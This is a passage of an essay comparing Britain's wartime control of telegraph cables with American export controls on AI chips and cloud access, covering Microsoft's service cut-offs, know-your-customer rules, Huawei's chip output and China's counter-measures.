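Unlike chip sellers, cloud providers can also withdraw what they supply almost at once. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza, but warned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. That August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content but had relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

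Microsoft could therefore confirm how much storage the ministry used and where, but it took journalists to reveal what the recordings were. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, before Microsoft acted, and that sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft after the cut-off.

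In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for, and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft said it was talking to the European Union about keeping the service going, and restored it within days. The sanctions were European, and Nayara said neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, so customers evidently have to worry about other governments besides the provider's own.

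### Customer checks and the rule of November 2026

The American government can use information about cloud customers only if providers collect it and pass it on. In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed requiring them to do so, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banking, where firms must verify who their clients are. Providers would check the identity of customers who rented more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than banning chip sales, because the government could limit how much compute a customer used and suspend access at any time.

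The Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its reporting requirement. The identity requirement was based on an older order.

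The government has since moved from watching such customers towards excluding them. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which the chip export controls did not prevent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, a data centre's owner has to know who its customers are and how much computing power they use. The rule may therefore bring about some of the checks that Egan and Heim wanted, though its purpose is to keep Chinese companies out.

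### When denial reduces what the controller can see

Until that rule, American export controls worked partly like the cable cuts. They made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips, which gave the companies a reason to rent them, and some of the rented chips were in data centres whose owners were American or open to American pressure. Few of the controls' designers seem to have planned for this, just as Britain's planners had not prepared to read diplomatic codes. Closing cloud access as well removes the advantage this gave the United States.

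Barring a country from foreign clouds can reduce what the controller observes. Suppose a country runs 70 of its 100 computing jobs on foreign clouds that the controller can observe, and 30 in its own data centres. If the controller bars it from those clouds and it moves 50 of the jobs home, it loses 20 jobs, but the share that the controller can observe falls from 70% to zero. Britain avoided this in 1914 because it cut Germany's lines but kept the remaining ones open to neutral governments' coded messages. The exception was Britain's 1915 protest to Sweden, which moved German traffic to a route that Room 40 wasn't watching.

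The loss may be worth accepting. Reading a telegram could reveal a government's secret intentions, whereas monitoring rented chips mostly reveals how much a customer is computing and when. The US government also has other ways to estimate China's computing power, such as satellite images of data centres and records of chip sales. If compute gives a rival a military or economic advantage, denying access may well be worth more than monitoring use. But a government that denies access shouldn't also expect the kind of intelligence Britain gained from its cables.

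## How rivals built around British cables, and are building around American chips

### New cables after 1899

Other powers began paying for their own cables about fifteen years before Britain cut Germany's. American cable cutting around Cuba in 1898 and British censorship during the Boer War had shown them how quickly they could lose contact with the rest of the world. In November 1899 the German government asked the Reichstag, its parliament, for money for a network. A new state-backed company opened a cable from Emden, on the North Sea coast, to New York in 1900. That October the postal minister wrote to the chancellor about a worldwide German system that would end the country's dependence on Britain.

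In France, the ministers of war, the navy and the colonies backed an 1899 resolution calling for independent national lines, and the government subsidised them heavily. President McKinley told Congress that a cable to America's new Pacific territories must be "wholly under the control of the United States", and a private company built one a few years later.

Porcellacchia and colleagues' cable database shows the same change. Between 1885 and 1898, countries other than Britain laid little cable, and did so irregularly. Their construction then rose quickly and stayed high for about a decade. A growing share duplicated routes where British owners already held more than two thirds of the cable. This suggests a concern for security, since a company interested only in profit would often avoid a well-served route, though busy routes also attract competitors.

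The Emden cable is weaker evidence of a reaction to the events of 1898 and 1899, because Germany had evidently wanted it long before the Boer War. The historian Heidi Tworek writes in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2016) that Britain refused landing rights for a German-American cable in the late 1890s after ten years of negotiations, so the line went through the Portuguese Azores instead.

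### Testing Headrick's claim

Headrick argued that Germany and France built their networks in reaction to British and American behaviour. Porcellacchia and colleagues tested a general version of this claim with data from 1850 to 2025. They counted the kilometres of new cable that each of twelve major cable-owning powers built on each route each year. They compared this with the number of disputes worldwide in which one state threatened another or made a show of force, averaged over five years. They also divided countries by how far their foreign policy differed from that of the leading power, defined as Britain before 1939 and the United States afterwards. They controlled for the traffic and existing cable on each route, the size of each economy, and lasting differences between countries and routes.

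When world threats were one standard deviation (8.3 disputes) higher, countries on good terms with the leading power built about 47% more cable, and countries on bad terms built about 122% more. These percentages come from an exponential model. The coefficient is 0.046 for countries on good terms, so their increase is e^(0.046 × 8.3) − 1. Bad relations add 0.050 to the coefficient, making the increase e^(0.096 × 8.3) − 1.

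This association doesn't prove that threats caused the building. The threat count is the same for every country in a given year, so anything else that changed in tense years, such as the price of cable, could account for part of the 47%. The gap between the two groups is harder to explain that way. The data also combine telegraph, telephone and fibre-optic cables, so the result supports Headrick's general idea more than his account of 1899. It can't show whether the new cables were useful in a war.

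### Why Germany's own cables failed

Germany's own cables were not much use, because Britain controlled the sea they crossed. The Emden cable and Germany's other main overseas lines all ran through the English Channel, where a single repair ship from Dover could reach them. A longer route around Scotland would have avoided Dover but would still have been exposed to the Royal Navy. German scholars of the 1890s had measured dependence by counting the cables each nation owned, and Tworek notes that they classed multinational companies as British if their headquarters were in London. The Emden cable was a success by that measure, which did not account for who controlled the route.

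Some recent cable projects change the route as well as the owner. Russia's Polar Express, under construction from Murmansk to Vladivostok, runs entirely within Russian jurisdiction.

### Radio and the plan for a world network

Germany invested early in radio, which had no cables to cut. Two electrical firms, Siemens & Halske and AEG, founded the radio company Telefunken in 1903 with the Kaiser's encouragement, and government contracts supplied 70–80% of its early revenue. A September 1913 newspaper report, *German Wireless Schemes*, described attempts to link Germany with Togo and Cameroon by radio, and plans for a chain of stations in the South Seas, as part of an ambition to be independent of English cables.

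Fear of British plans drove much of this spending, and some of the fear was mistaken. In 1908 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, believed that the British-based Marconi company was planning a worldwide radio monopoly, though he had no specific evidence. But the British government was on poor terms with Marconi and cancelled a contract for an imperial radio chain in 1913.

The Allies soon captured the colonial stations, but they could not reach the transmitter at Nauen. According to Tworek (2014), in *Wireless Telegraphy*, it was the only European station that could transmit to North America in 1914. Early in 1915, about a tenth of its transmissions to the United States failed to arrive. By November 1915, its signals had reached Honolulu, nearly 14,500 kilometres away. For two-way communication, though, Germany also needed powerful stations at the other end.

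From mid-1916 German ministries planned a world radio network. Germany had lost its colonial stations, so the ministries chose sites in neutral countries: Mexico, China, the Dutch East Indies and somewhere in South America. Telefunken would pose as an ordinary private contractor while German war funds secretly covered its costs. The War Ministry expected the network and improvements to existing stations to cost two to three million marks.

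In China, Britain helped to block the plan. A Danish engineer working secretly for Telefunken signed a contract with the Chinese government in November 1917, but had to prove by May 1918 that he had £500,000. He couldn't safely explain this to Berlin, because his letters and telegrams crossed enemy territory. Meanwhile, the British embassy was pressing China to choose Marconi. Telefunken hesitated. By the time one of its executives reached Copenhagen to arrange the money, the Dane had given up and transferred the contract to a Japanese-linked company to keep it from Marconi.

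British pressure was only one cause. The American break with Germany in February 1917 ended plans to make equipment in the United States, and Swedish suppliers delivered more than six months late. In Java, where the Dutch authorities were helpful, engineers did not establish reliable contact with Nauen before the war ended.

German officials thought radio more secure than it was, and Britain's Room 40 was reading many of their naval signals. Radio therefore made it harder for Britain to cut off German communications but easier to intercept them. Radio worked best for messages that Germany wanted everyone to hear. By October 1916 a German news agency that used the Nauen radio station was reaching about 2,000 American newspapers, although its reports did little to change neutral opinion.

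### The American alternative

The United States, which fought on Britain's side, did more than Germany to end its dependence on British cables. *Nexus* (Winkler, 2008), the standard history, describes how American officials discovered the value of global communications during the war. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, British companies controlled most of the remaining cables between Europe and the rest of the world, and the means to make and lay more, according to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

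The US Navy was already among the leaders in long-range radio, which gave the government a way around the British network. The day after declaring war, the government took over a Marconi station at New Brunswick, New Jersey, which became its main radio link with Europe. The war also led Washington to support more American-controlled cables, and the United States and Britain, though allies, competed over both cables and radio during the war and just after it. In 1919 General Electric, with the Navy's encouragement, bought Marconi's American business and used it to form the Radio Corporation of America.

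The United States still took a long time to succeed. Porcellacchia and colleagues date its dominance of world telecommunications only from 1945. But the United States could build in relative safety, because Britain could hardly cut American cables or seize American stations without losing an ally it badly needed.

### Chinese chips in 2026

China has had four years to respond to the American chip controls, and its output of AI chips is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million, and its chips are much more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's is equivalent to about 23 million. By this measure, Huawei will produce less than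 4% as much as Nvidia, or 6% on Epoch's estimate most favourable to Huawei.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips, 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But Huawei's software is less mature, so the gap in practice is probably wider than the hardware gap.

The Chinese press emphasises progress. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next chip early in 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of their home market for AI chips, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, an article in Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China, Huawei and its local rivals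 can reach that share without making enough chips to meet demand.

### Foreign memory and tools

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chips stacked on top of one another so that data can reach the processor quickly. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 510,000 or so use foreign HBM, mostly from stocks that will run out this year, and about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used Korean memory and processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

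Even the figure of 240,000 is uncertain. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships. The Investor, a Korean business site, passes on a report that two Chinese chip designers are testing more advanced HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and could use it in products in 2027. CXMT has not confirmed this.

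Chinese factories also rely on foreign machines. Foreign companies still account for about three quarters of chip-making equipment sales in China, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. But since mid-2024 the five largest foreign suppliers' sales there have fallen by about 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown by 36% a year.

China is therefore partly repeating Germany's mistake, although neither Epoch AI nor Rhodium Group mentions the Emden cable. A Chinese-owned chip factory that runs on Dutch and Japanese machines is vulnerable because foreign governments can block its spare parts and new equipment, just as Britain could cut a German-owned cable in the Channel. Germany could not change its geography, but China can develop its own machines and memory, so its weakness is less permanent.

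### Efficient models and distillation

Chinese developers have also reduced the computing power they need. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by managing memory better and training on artificially generated data. The nearest equivalent in the telegraph case is radio, which let Germany send messages without a cable. But an efficient model still needs chips, and American companies can adopt the same techniques, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers generally publish them.

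The gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its controls, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. How much of this China achieved on its own is disputed. Some Chinese companies have trained models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

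Graylin replies that most AI companies distil one another's models, and that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. Rhodium Group lists distillation as one of several causes, along with better algorithms, evasion of the controls and gaps in the rules. If distillation contributed a lot, the narrow gap is weaker evidence of Chinese independence, because American companies could slow China's progress by detecting and blocking distillation. Graylin acknowledges that the owners of closed American models can trace distillation more easily than Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

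### Allies that want their own compute

America's partners also have reasons to reduce their dependence. Chatham House argues that Washington changes policy so often that it is risky for them to entrust their security to AI systems they don't control. They saw this risk when Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model from all users days after launch, because someone had found a way around its safeguards and export controls forced a shutdown. Rhodium Group reports that the withdrawal caused a backlash in friendly countries and added to the appeal of models that users can download and run themselves, because nobody can revoke their access.

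The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among those promoting large data centres at home. Projects announced in India since 2025 would need nearly 20 gigawatts of power if companies built them all. Most of these countries will still have to buy American chips, because only the United States can currently supply AI computing equipment at scale. A national data centre protects its owner from being cut off by a foreign cloud company, but not from a refusal to sell it the next generation of chips. Huawei has tried to sell small numbers of chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but had little success under American pressure.

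### China's counter-controls

China can also retaliate, because it refines most of the world's supply of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. In October 2025 it announced that magnets made anywhere would need a Chinese licence if they contained as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. It then postponed the rule for a year under a truce in which the United States suspended its own rule extending export controls to the foreign affiliates of restricted companies. Germany had no similar hold over the telegraph industry, since Britain controlled the gutta-percha that insulated the cables.

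Mineral controls also encourage substitution. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, notes that Japan found new suppliers after a dispute with China in 2010 sent rare-earth prices soaring. But new mines outside China take about eight years to open on average, so China's leverage should last at least until the end of the decade.

### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Graylin argues that American chip controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from local suppliers, whose chip-making products are now only one or two generations behind the best Western ones. Graylin also argues that Washington will have less leverage in later negotiations as China relies less on American technology. Chatham House adds that controls on chips miss much of what now improves AI, including better algorithms and wider use of existing models. The rapid growth of Chinese toolmakers supports Graylin's argument,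 but China was already trying to become self-sufficient before the October 2022 controls. It had no significant memory producers in 2015 and several by 2022. The controls probably sped up this effort, but nobody has shown by how much.

Camba argues that chip controls will last because the technology keeps advancing. By the time China can copy one generation of chips, American companies are selling a better one. Smuggling has not closed the gap either. Camba cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024, equal to 6–10% of China's AI computing capacity, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Camba also assumed that China would keep buying weaker American chips and so help pay for the next generation, but sales of the H200 there have since stalled.

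The best evidence that the controls gain time for the United States is the gap in spending on data centres. American companies spent about five times as much as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese developers name the shortage of computing power as a main obstacle, according to Rhodium Group. Money and demand also differ between the two countries, so the controls can't account for the whole gap. Even Graylin accepts that the controls have limited China's chipmakers in the short term, and that they might give the United States time to prepare if a war broke out.

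Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. A lead in chips doesn't produce an equal lead in models, where the gap is two or three months. The extra computing power matters more for running models at scale. A company with 25 times as much computing power can serve far more customers and run many more experiments, even if its best model is only slightly better.
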